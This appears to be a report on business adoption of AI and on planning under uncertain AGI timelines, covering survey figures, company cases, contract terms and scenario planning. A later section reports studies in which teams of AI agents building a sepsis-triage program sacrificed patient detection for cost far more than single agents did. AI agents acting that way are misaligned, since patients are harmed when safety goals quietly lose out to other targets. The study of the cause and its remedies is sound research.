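The highest adoption figure, 88%, comes from the Stanford AI Index 2026, as reported in Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*. In past editions, the Index took its adoption figure from a McKinsey survey of managers around the world, which counts an organisation as an adopter if at least one department uses AI.

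| Respondents | What counts as adoption | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes | Use in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | The same | Spring 2026 | 37% |
| US individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Organisations worldwide | Use in at least one function | 2026 edition of the Index | 88% |

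The first two rows are the most useful for judging how far AI has spread, because the sample represents all firms, including those with no interest in AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same Census survey, reports that 32% of employees worked for a firm that used AI around the end of 2025, though many of them may never have used it themselves. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used AI.

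Comparing these figures with earlier ones is risky. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau switched from asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI used in "any of its business functions". A law firm that used AI only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Firms have forecast their short-term use of AI fairly accurately. In early 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. Around the end of 2025, firms expected 22% to be using AI within six months. The rate had reached 19.8% by early May, a few weeks before the end of that period. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, so adoption may have picked up since.

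Anthropic's sales are growing much faster than the share of US firms using AI. That share grew by a few percentage points over the winter and spring. The number of organisations spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose about twelvefold in a year, to nearly 12,000. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about 15 times the figure a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Anthropic also sells abroad and has taken customers from competitors, but the main reason for the difference is most likely that organisations already using AI began using far more of it.

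Even $100,000 is a small sum for a large company. BCG found that companies planned to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026. For a company with the median revenue in IBM's survey, that is about $99 million, so a $100,000 contract with Anthropic would be about a thousandth of the budget. A customer that passes the threshold is probably past the trial stage, but it may have given Claude to a few dozen programmers and changed nothing else.

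### From access to profit

Fewer companies use AI regularly than pay for it, fewer still have reorganised work around it, and even fewer earn more money from it.

Chief executives in IBM's survey estimated that only 25% of their workforce used AI regularly, although 86% said their employees had the skills to work with it. The 25% estimate may be too low, because executives don't see how employees use AI through personal accounts.

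Fewer companies have reorganised work. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Deloitte found that 15% of surveyed leaders had agents working together at scale, and many of those had put them on low-risk tasks with low returns. In IBM's survey, companies that had redesigned five areas of the business were four times as likely to report achieving the full benefits they had planned. IBM acknowledges that this is an association. Well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and meeting their targets.

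Most companies had seen little financial benefit from AI by early 2026. In a January survey by PwC (2026), 56% of chief executives said AI had brought them neither higher revenue nor lower costs. State of AI's *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* describes a study from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which nearly 90% of about 6,000 executives in four countries reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Those three years include 2023 and 2024, when agents could do little, so the result is weaker evidence of what companies get from AI today.

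About a quarter of S&P 500 companies now claim measurable benefits from AI, up from 14% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits*. Companies choose what to tell investors, though, and nobody audits these claims as a group. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), which analyzed 490,000 transcripts of calls with investors, found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains.

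Chief executives have been poor at predicting how their own companies would use AI. In 2024, 49% of those IBM surveyed expected AI investment to be aimed mainly at growth by 2026. In 2025 only 15% expected this, and in 2026 the actual share was 10%. Another 53% were mainly piloting AI and 30% were seeking efficiency, according to Business Today. The figures are not fully comparable because IBM asked about generative AI in 2024 and about agents in 2026. Even so, these executives expected to do more with AI by 2026 than they did, although most forecasters underestimated what it would be able to do by then. Now 72% expect to be investing mainly for growth by 2030.

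To establish whether AI caused a gain, researchers need to compare similar people with and without it rather than rely on surveys. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, makes this comparison using records from 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers improved most, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality fell a little.

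This is strong evidence that AI can raise productivity in one well-suited job, even with a model far weaker than those of 2026. It isn't evidence of higher profit, since the company would gain only if it used the saved time to handle more customers or employ fewer people.

METR found the opposite in a 2025 experiment. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software they knew well and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal, and METR has since found a modest speed-up. The programmers' misjudgement still matters because most surveys of AI's benefits rely on similar self-reported estimates.

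### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, Fortune reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing (Estrada, 2025). The figure alarmed investors, and people still quote it. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project.

The MIT report uses 5% or 95% for three different measurements. It says that 95% of organisations were getting no return, that 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", as quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), and that 5% of custom business tools reached production. A custom tool that saved an organisation $500,000 a year would count as having reached production but not as extracting millions, and the organisation would not be among the 95% getting no return.

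The figures for custom tools also undermine the headline. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. On those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot reached production, so the failure rate for pilots would be about 75%. Most of the 95% that did not reach production never ran a pilot. General chatbots were much more widely adopted, with nearly 40% of organisations saying they had deployed them.

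The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 leaders and reviewed about 300 public projects. This evidence can show why projects stall, but it is too limited to establish a precise rate for all companies. Fortune later argued that investors had misread the report as an indictment of AI as a whole. A critic who writes as msukhareva points out that NANDA promotes its own standard for connecting agents, so it benefits if readers conclude that existing tools don't work. The critic still considers the method basically sound, with significant limitations.

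More carefully stated, the claim is that few companies could show a large financial gain from custom AI tools in the first half of 2025. PwC's result supports this narrower claim with a larger sample. Neither result shows that the technology failed, because a company may end a pilot when it lacks data, loses the budget, or finds that a standard product has overtaken the custom tool.

### What Gartner predicted for agents

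Gartner (2025) predicted in August 2025 that up to 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5%. The forecast is hard to score because "up to" sets no lower limit, so a result of 10% would be consistent with it. It also counts applications, while most surveys count organisations. A software supplier that adds an agent to its payroll program makes it available to thousands of customers at once, even if none of them use it.

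The surveys of organisations disagree widely:

| Survey | Period | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 360 managers of business software | May to June 2025 | Piloting or deploying some form of agent | 75% |
| KPMG | First, third and fourth quarters of 2025 | Deployed agents | 11%, 42%, 26% |
| Gartner, technology executives | 2026 edition | Deployed agents | 17% |
| IBM, 1,667 senior executives | April to June 2026 | Agents acting across workflows | 48% |

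The first row comes from Gartner (2025), which also found that only 15% were considering fully autonomous agents (ones that work without human oversight). The 17% comes from Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, and the last row comes from EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. IBM surveyed people responsible for AI, who tend to work at companies that already have it. Piloting is much easier than deploying, which probably explains most of the gap between the first row and the 17%.

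KPMG said that the fall from 42% to 26% in a quarter didn't match what it saw among leading clients. Companies rarely remove that much software in three months. Respondents may have become stricter about what they called an agent because suppliers had used the word so broadly. Whatever the reason, such a large swing makes the figure a poor basis for planning.

Gartner was more pessimistic in June 2025, forecasting that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. Its evidence included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, according to MSP Channel's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will Be cancelled*. The attendees were self-selected and may not represent companies in general. The deadline is more than a year away, and no survey has yet counted cancellations.

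The two forecasts are compatible, because companies could cancel many of the agents they tried to build themselves while getting others in software they already rent. Anyone scoring the second forecast in 2028 should separate projects that companies abandoned from those they replaced with something better.

### Five companies

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work with AI agents, supported by a team. Engineer's Codex reported in November 2026 that the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. A team of five, at $250,000 a year each, would have cost between $1.25 million and $2.5 million over that time. The saving is large even after adding several months of pay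 for the people involved. But GitHub sells coding AI, so it may have an interest in presenting the project favorably. Rewriting software also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

Bank of America told investors that AI had cut the coding part of its software work by 30%, saving the equivalent of about 2,000 people, according to *What Corporate America Is Saying About AI Adoption On Earnings Calls*. The bank has 18,000 people who code, so saving 30% of all their work would equal 5,400 people. The lower figure would make sense if they spend a bit more than a third of their time writing code and the rest on meetings, testing and design. The bank didn't say in its statement what the AI cost or whether the payroll shrank.

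The Italian insurer Unipol uses an AI platform to monitor its computer systems. It now monitors all system events in near real time, up from 26%, and responds in 90 seconds instead of 20 minutes. IBM, which published the case but gives no price, says the platform analysed more than 800 events in two months and passed "only 538", or about two-thirds, to people. The platform was evidently much better at noticing problems quickly than at solving them alone, but noticing them quickly still helps an insurer keep its systems running.

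In 2026, Uber's chief technology officer warned that the company was using up its full-year AI budget early. By August, four times as many employees were using the most advanced models as in January, and Uber's cost per token had fallen sharply, according to Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026). If each employee used the same number of tokens as before, the cost per token would have had to fall by 75% to keep the bill level. Cognizant sells services for controlling such costs and doesn't give Uber's total spending, so the case is better evidence of wider use than of savings.

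The Swedish payments company Klarna partly reversed its shift to AI customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and that it expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing so much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Its original count of chats was probably accurate, but the count didn't show whether customers were satisfied.

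### Why adoption trails ability

Executives name data as an obstacle more often than anything else. In Deloitte's survey, 72% said they lacked unified, accessible data. An agent that handles refunds needs to see the order, the payment and the returns policy. If the company keeps these in three systems that identify the same customer by different numbers, even a capable model may refund the wrong person.

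Old software makes this worse because many companies run programs designed for employees to use through a screen, with no reliable way for another program to read or change the records. Someone has to build, test and maintain the connection, and 67% of Deloitte's respondents said integration was too costly and complex. Better models should help, since agents can write the connecting code, as GitHub's rewrite suggests.

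The cost of errors can cancel out most of the savings from a fairly reliable agent. An agent that processes 10,000 invoices a month and saves $4 of labour on each would save $40,000. If it gets 2% wrong and each mistake costs $150 to find and fix, the errors would cost $30,000.

| Error rate | Mistakes a month | Cost of mistakes | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 2% | 200 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
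| 3% | 300 | $45,000 | –$5,000 |

A change of one percentage point in accuracy, which would hardly show on a benchmark, determines whether the company should use the agent, so adoption could come suddenly. If a model improves from 97% to 99% accuracy, a monthly loss of $5,000 becomes a saving of $25,000.

Liability usually stays with the company that uses the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong advice about a discounted fare, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's advice. The airline owed only a few hundred dollars, but liability for similar errors in mortgages or medical claims would cost far more. Companies therefore review agents carefully before letting them act. In IBM's survey of 1,667 executives, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by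 AI.

In another IBM survey, of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, according to CIO Dive. Only 11% of the executives felt prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year. 70% also said that teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track, so in some companies unofficial use is spreading while the official process is slow.

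Eighty-six per cent of executives say their employees already have the skills they need. If they are right, staff are a smaller obstacle than executives' talk of retraining suggests. But employees who know how to use a model may still have no reason to. Someone whose job is approving forms gains little from finishing sooner if the next department still takes a week. IBM attributes the gap mainly to how companies organise work, which fits what happened at Unipol and Bank of America, where AI sped up one part of a longer process.

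Procurement also delays adoption, because companies buy by the year while developers release models every few weeks. According to Corporate Board Member's *CEO-Board Survey Finds Big Workforce Changes Ahead Due To AI*, 52% of surveyed directors and chief executives said their boards reviewed AI quarterly, and 13% reported no formal review. A board that meets quarterly would have met once or twice between the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. A company that takes nine months to test, approve and install a model will end up with one that its developer has already replaced, possibly with a much cheaper one.

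## How to plan adoption when the date is uncertain

A company that takes nine months to approve and install a model has to commit money before it knows what the next models will do. It can still plan sensibly, because few of its decisions depend on the exact year AGI arrives. The five steps below are turning the published dates into a few scenarios, sorting decisions by whether the date changes them, preferring reversible actions, setting triggers for the next action, and giving every decision an owner and a review date.

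### Step 1: Turn dates into scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat possible wars. Defence planners prepare for cases that are plausible, serious and difficult, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which is about government emergency planning, similarly argues that a plan must account for the full range of forecasts, not just the most likely one.

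The scenarios should cover the period of the company's commitment. For a three-year contract that starts in January 2027, the company needs to know what AI might do by the end of 2029, and it can ignore whether AGI would arrive in 2035 or 2050.

Several organisations have published scenarios that a company can adapt. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook last updated in August 2026, describes three scenarios for the next 36 months. It gives a 5% chance that progress nearly stops, 50% that it continues at its recent pace and 45% that it accelerates. These figures are the institute's judgement. They predate METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic, so the 45% may now be too low.

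Even if a company knew exactly when AGI would arrive, it could not work out how many staff it needed from AI's abilities alone. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, without giving probabilities. Two follow its middle path, on which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear. In the other, AI pushes people out of most tasks and many lose their jobs.

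The company then has to restate each scenario in terms of its own work. An insurer might write "by the end of 2029, agents settle simple motor claims without help for less than $5 each". Two or three people should estimate the probabilities separately. The company should keep all their answers instead of averaging them, because the next step tests whether the differences matter.

### Step 2: Sort decisions by whether the date changes them

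Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worth making no matter when AGI arrives from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The appliedAI Institute similarly sorts 33 measures for European policymakers. It considers 20 worthwhile at any pace of progress, eight worthwhile unless progress stalls, and five worthwhile only if progress accelerates.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) lists "no-regret" moves for businesses, such as small experiments on low-risk problems, better data, and staff training. The list came from workshops with strategy executives and omits costs, but a move can help in every scenario and still cost more than it is worth. Sarma and colleagues see the same danger in preparing for early AGI, since a planner can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a bad enough outcome. A planner can guard against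 this by working out how likely the outcome has to be to justify the precaution's cost.

Suppose an insurer is automating its claims under a three-year contract. Making the model easy to replace costs an extra $1.5 million now, which pays for software that separates the model from the insurer's other systems and for tests to run on any replacement. If a much better system arrives within the contract, the insurer saves $5 million by switching without a rebuild. If none arrives, it has wasted the $1.5 million.

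expected gain = chance of a much better system × $5 million − $1.5 million

The gain is zero when the chance is 1.5 ÷ 5, or 30%. If the chance is higher, the insurer should pay for the flexible version. "Much better" could mean a system that halves the cost of a settled claim, which is a much easier standard to meet than AGI.

Suppose three planners agree that the chance of such a system is 5% if progress stalls, 50% if it continues and 95% if it accelerates, but disagree about which will happen.

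| Planner | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates | Chance of a much better system | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI within two years | 0% | 20% | 80% | 86% | $2.8 million |
| Uses the appliedAI Institute's figures | 5% | 50% | 45% | 68% | $1.9 million |
| Doubts that AGI will come before 2050 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 32% | $0.1 million |

All three would pay, so the insurer can approve the spending without settling when AGI will arrive. The sceptic only just agrees, though. If the $5 million saving comes two years after the spending and the insurer discounts future money at 10% a year, the saving is worth $4.1 million today and the threshold rises to 36%. Only the sceptic would then refuse. The insurer would therefore use its time better by checking the $5 million estimate than by debating AGI again.

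The date does matter when deciding whether to stop recruiting trainees. Suppose each trainee hired in January 2027 costs the insurer $100,000 more than they produce during two years of training, then saves it $50,000 a year for five years compared with hiring an experienced person. The insurer gains $150,000 per trainee if the experienced job still exists, and loses $100,000 if AI takes it over by the end of 2028. Recruiting pays only if the chance of AI taking over the job by then is below 60%.

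A planner who puts the chance at 80% expects to lose $50,000 on each trainee and would stop recruiting, while one who puts it at 10% expects to gain $125,000 and would continue. Agreeing on costs would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about the date.

For a company deciding whether to keep training juniors, the relevant date is when AI can do an experienced worker's job, which may be years after it can do a trainee's. The appliedAI Institute expects companies to hire fewer juniors even if progress stalls, because AI already handles routine analysis. Training becomes more expensive when AI does that work, since trainees produce less while they learn, but the company still needs some of them to become experienced workers.

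### Step 3: Prefer steps that can be reversed

When a decision depends on the date, the company should look for a version it can reverse. The insurer could halve its trainee intake but keep its teachers and university links. If AI develops more slowly than expected, the insurer can increase the intake again the following year. If it closes the programme for three years, it will later lack people with three to five years' experience, and they will be expensive to hire if its competitors also stopped training them.

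The same reasoning applies to an agent's permissions. An agent can start by drafting payments for a person to send, then send small ones itself, then larger ones, and the company can withdraw each permission in an afternoon. Going back is much harder once the company has dismissed the people who made the payments and nobody remembers how the exceptions worked. Running the old process alongside the new one for a few months costs money, but it lets the company compare the two before giving the agent more permissions.

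### Step 4: Set triggers for the next step

A trigger is an observation that a company chooses in advance as a reason to reconsider a decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would cast doubt on longer timelines, which are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

These triggers are useful for checking scenarios but hard to apply. The first has arguably been met already for software that is easy to check, but not for other projects. Applying the second requires deciding whether "substantially automated" covers only the research that Claude leads at Anthropic or also the much larger share on which it collaborates.

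A company can define triggers on its own work much more precisely. The figures below are illustrations.

| What the company observes | Example of a threshold | Decision to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on its own tasks | At most 1% on 2,000 past invoices | Letting the agent approve small invoices |
| Price per completed task, including checks and failed attempts | Less than half the cost by hand for two quarters | Extending the agent to a second office |
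| Cases that staff have to take over or redo | Fewer than 5% | Checking a sample instead of every case |
| Insurer's terms | Cover for the agent's errors costs less than the checks it would replace | Raising the agent's payment limit |

The test set needs enough cases to distinguish a profitable error rate from an unprofitable one. The invoice agent in the previous section saved money at a 1% error rate and lost money at 3%. On 200 invoices, those rates would produce about two and six errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 2,000 invoices, they would produce about 20 and 60, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. The company should keep the test set private and run it on every new model, so that it can tell whether the models have improved or only the tasks have changed.

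An insurer's terms are worth watching because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. But the terms can lag behind the technology, and an insurer with few past claims to study may refuse to cover an AI agent that works well.

Sarma and colleagues advise against policies that take effect automatically when AI crosses a threshold. AI has already passed professional examinations and many benchmarks that seemed remarkable beforehand, but no single one led governments to change policy dramatically. It is hard to say in advance what crossing a threshold will mean. A sensible compromise is for a company to require a meeting within two weeks of a trigger, with a default decision that takes effect unless somebody gives a written reason against it.

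The right kind of evidence also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues want to base security measures on what models can do in the laboratory, and economic adjustment on observable effects. A bank should therefore strengthen its defences when a developer demonstrates a new hacking ability, before criminals can buy it, but wait for measured results on its own work before changing the size of a department.

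### Step 5: Assign owners and review dates

Each decision needs one named person with the authority to change it. A committee can advise, but if several departments share responsibility for a trigger, each may assume that another is watching it. That person should record the decision, the probabilities behind it, the triggers, and the date the decision will lapse if nobody renews it.

Quarterly reviews suit most contracts and budgets. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. The company should also hold a review at once when a new model passes its tests, prices change by a large amount, or a serious error occurs. At each review the owner should compare earlier forecasts with what happened, so that after two years the company has its own record for judging whose estimates to trust.

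### Contract terms

A company choosing a contract length has to guess how soon it will want to leave. If a supplier charges $2 million a year on annual terms and offers 15% off for a three-year commitment, a company that commits and stays for three years saves $0.9 million. One that commits but wants to leave after the first year has to pay $5.1 million instead of the $2 million it would have paid on annual terms, so it loses $3.1 million. The commitment saves money on average only if the chance of wanting to leave that early is below 22.5%. A company can also get a discount without tying itself to one developer by committing to a cloud platform that sells several developers' models.

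The company also needs a right to switch providers. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide to hiring outside firms to install AI agents, recommends migration rights if a third party materially changes its prices, terms, use of data, security or model performance. These rights are of little use unless the company can take its instructions, logs and test results when it switches.

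A supplier may also withdraw the model. tianpan.co's *The LLM Contract Clauses That Actually Matter* (2026), an engineer's blog post, says developers retire models every 12 to 18 months and ranks this as the contract risk most likely to cause trouble. At that rate, a three-year contract would outlast two or three models. The buyer should ask for several months' notice, a period when both the old and new models run, and the right to leave without a fee if the replacement fails its tests. A notice clause would not have helped when Anthropic withdrew two models overnight in June 2026 after a government order, so important processes also need a second model that the company has already tested.

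Acceptance tests need more care for agents than for ordinary software because an agent may do a task correctly once and fail the next time. Mayer Brown suggests requiring a minimum success rate on an agreed set of tasks. It also recommends measuring how often the agent finishes, hands over to a person or produces work that somebody has to redo. Because nobody knows at the start how much an agent can automate, a company can pay for the design by the hour and agree on a fixed price or shared savings once the work is clearer. In Mayer Brown's example of shared savings, each second cut from a process saves the customer $100 a month, and the firm that built the system receives $50 of that for a time.

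A company that is liable for its agent's mistakes, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's, often can't recover much of its loss from the supplier. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers often provide software "as is", exclude lost profits and cap their total liability at the fees paid. If a company pays $200,000 a year for an agent that misprices a product and costs it $3 million in profit, it could recover at most $200,000 under such a cap, and probably nothing, because lost profits are excluded.

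Mayer Brown proposes that the party with practical control over a decision bear more of the risk. This is fair but hard to apply when a failure involves the customer's data, the installer's design and the developer's latest update. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing on a Berkeley law journal's blog, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while many systems pass work between agents built by different companies.

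Large buyers have some room to negotiate. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, sees sophisticated customers asking for terms closer to those of a service contract. Faegre Drinker suggests having the supplier run the agent and sell the finished work, which makes it easier to hold the supplier to a result. Small buyers of standard products will often have to accept the supplier's terms. Clifford Chance advises companies with weak contractual protection to limit what the agent can do and to require a person's approval for any action that is irreversible or has legal or financial consequences.

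### Supervising teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents, and testing one agent does not show how a team will behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams could get more done while giving less attention to safety and ethics (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, 2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause and ways to correct it (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

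In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not meet both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73, at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

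In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five and one with two less capable models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models, but only partly. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. Naming a safety lead without writing the specification worked for most models but not all.

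Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model check the agents' records to see whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. The written specification hardly changed the behaviours, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious about its own part.

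The evidence is weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points. The three behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model. All the tests used Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, but a hospital might want a different balance from either.

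The remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway. A company should give one agent explicit responsibility for the whole result, write down what counts as harm, and test the complete system on real cases. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, since the same model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. The named employee from step 5 remains accountable and needs the power to suspend the agents immediately. Naming an agent as safety lead doesn't remove the company's legal liability.

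### How plans fail

An early sign that a company is planning on one date is a budget that counts on savings from AI in a particular quarter, with no alternative version in case they come late. A plan can also depend on a single date without mentioning AGI, for example by assuming that next year's models will be much like this year's. Sarma and colleagues caution against anchoring on futures that seem both probable and comfortable.

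Experts may keep disagreeing about AGI until it arrives or clearly fails to, and waiting for them to agree can lose a company money. A company that could save $25,000 a month with an invoice agent available today forgoes $300,000 in savings by waiting a year. The Government Office for Science expects that better ways of integrating AI could bring gains even if progress slows sharply. Waiting six weeks for a cheaper model can be sensible because the delay has an end. It is a bad sign if a company has renewed a pilot twice without anyone saying what result would end it.

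Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) found in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* that many companies were cutting staff because of what AI might soon do. *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* says that 39% of the 1,006 executives they surveyed reported low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21% large ones.

Expectations that AI will soon reduce headcount have a poor record. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of survey respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, and 39% expected it to do so in the next year. Angelo (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at large companies in which 80% had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. This doesn't support the idea that AI pays for itself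 through job cuts, though it doesn't show that the cuts did harm either.

Early job cuts may also make AI less useful. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of job-satisfaction reviews alongside company results, and found that layoffs justified by AI made employees feel worse about the technology. Those feelings were among the strongest predictors of whether a company using AI became more productive. The link could run both ways, since working for a successful company may also make staff happier. The warning sign is a headcount target that managers set before anyone has measured the agent's error rate. Correcting early cuts can mean hiring again, as Klarna did when it resumed recruiting customer-service staff.

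**Depending on one supplier.** The World Economic Forum advises companies to spread their AI tools and infrastructure across providers in the scenario where AI advances fastest and workers are least prepared. This advice is just as sound in an ordinary year, when suppliers change prices and retire models. Two products that run on the same developer's model count as one supplier, and two models that the company can reach only through one cloud may too. A company that hasn't run its test set on a second supplier's model in the past six months doesn't know whether it can switch, even if its contract allows it to.
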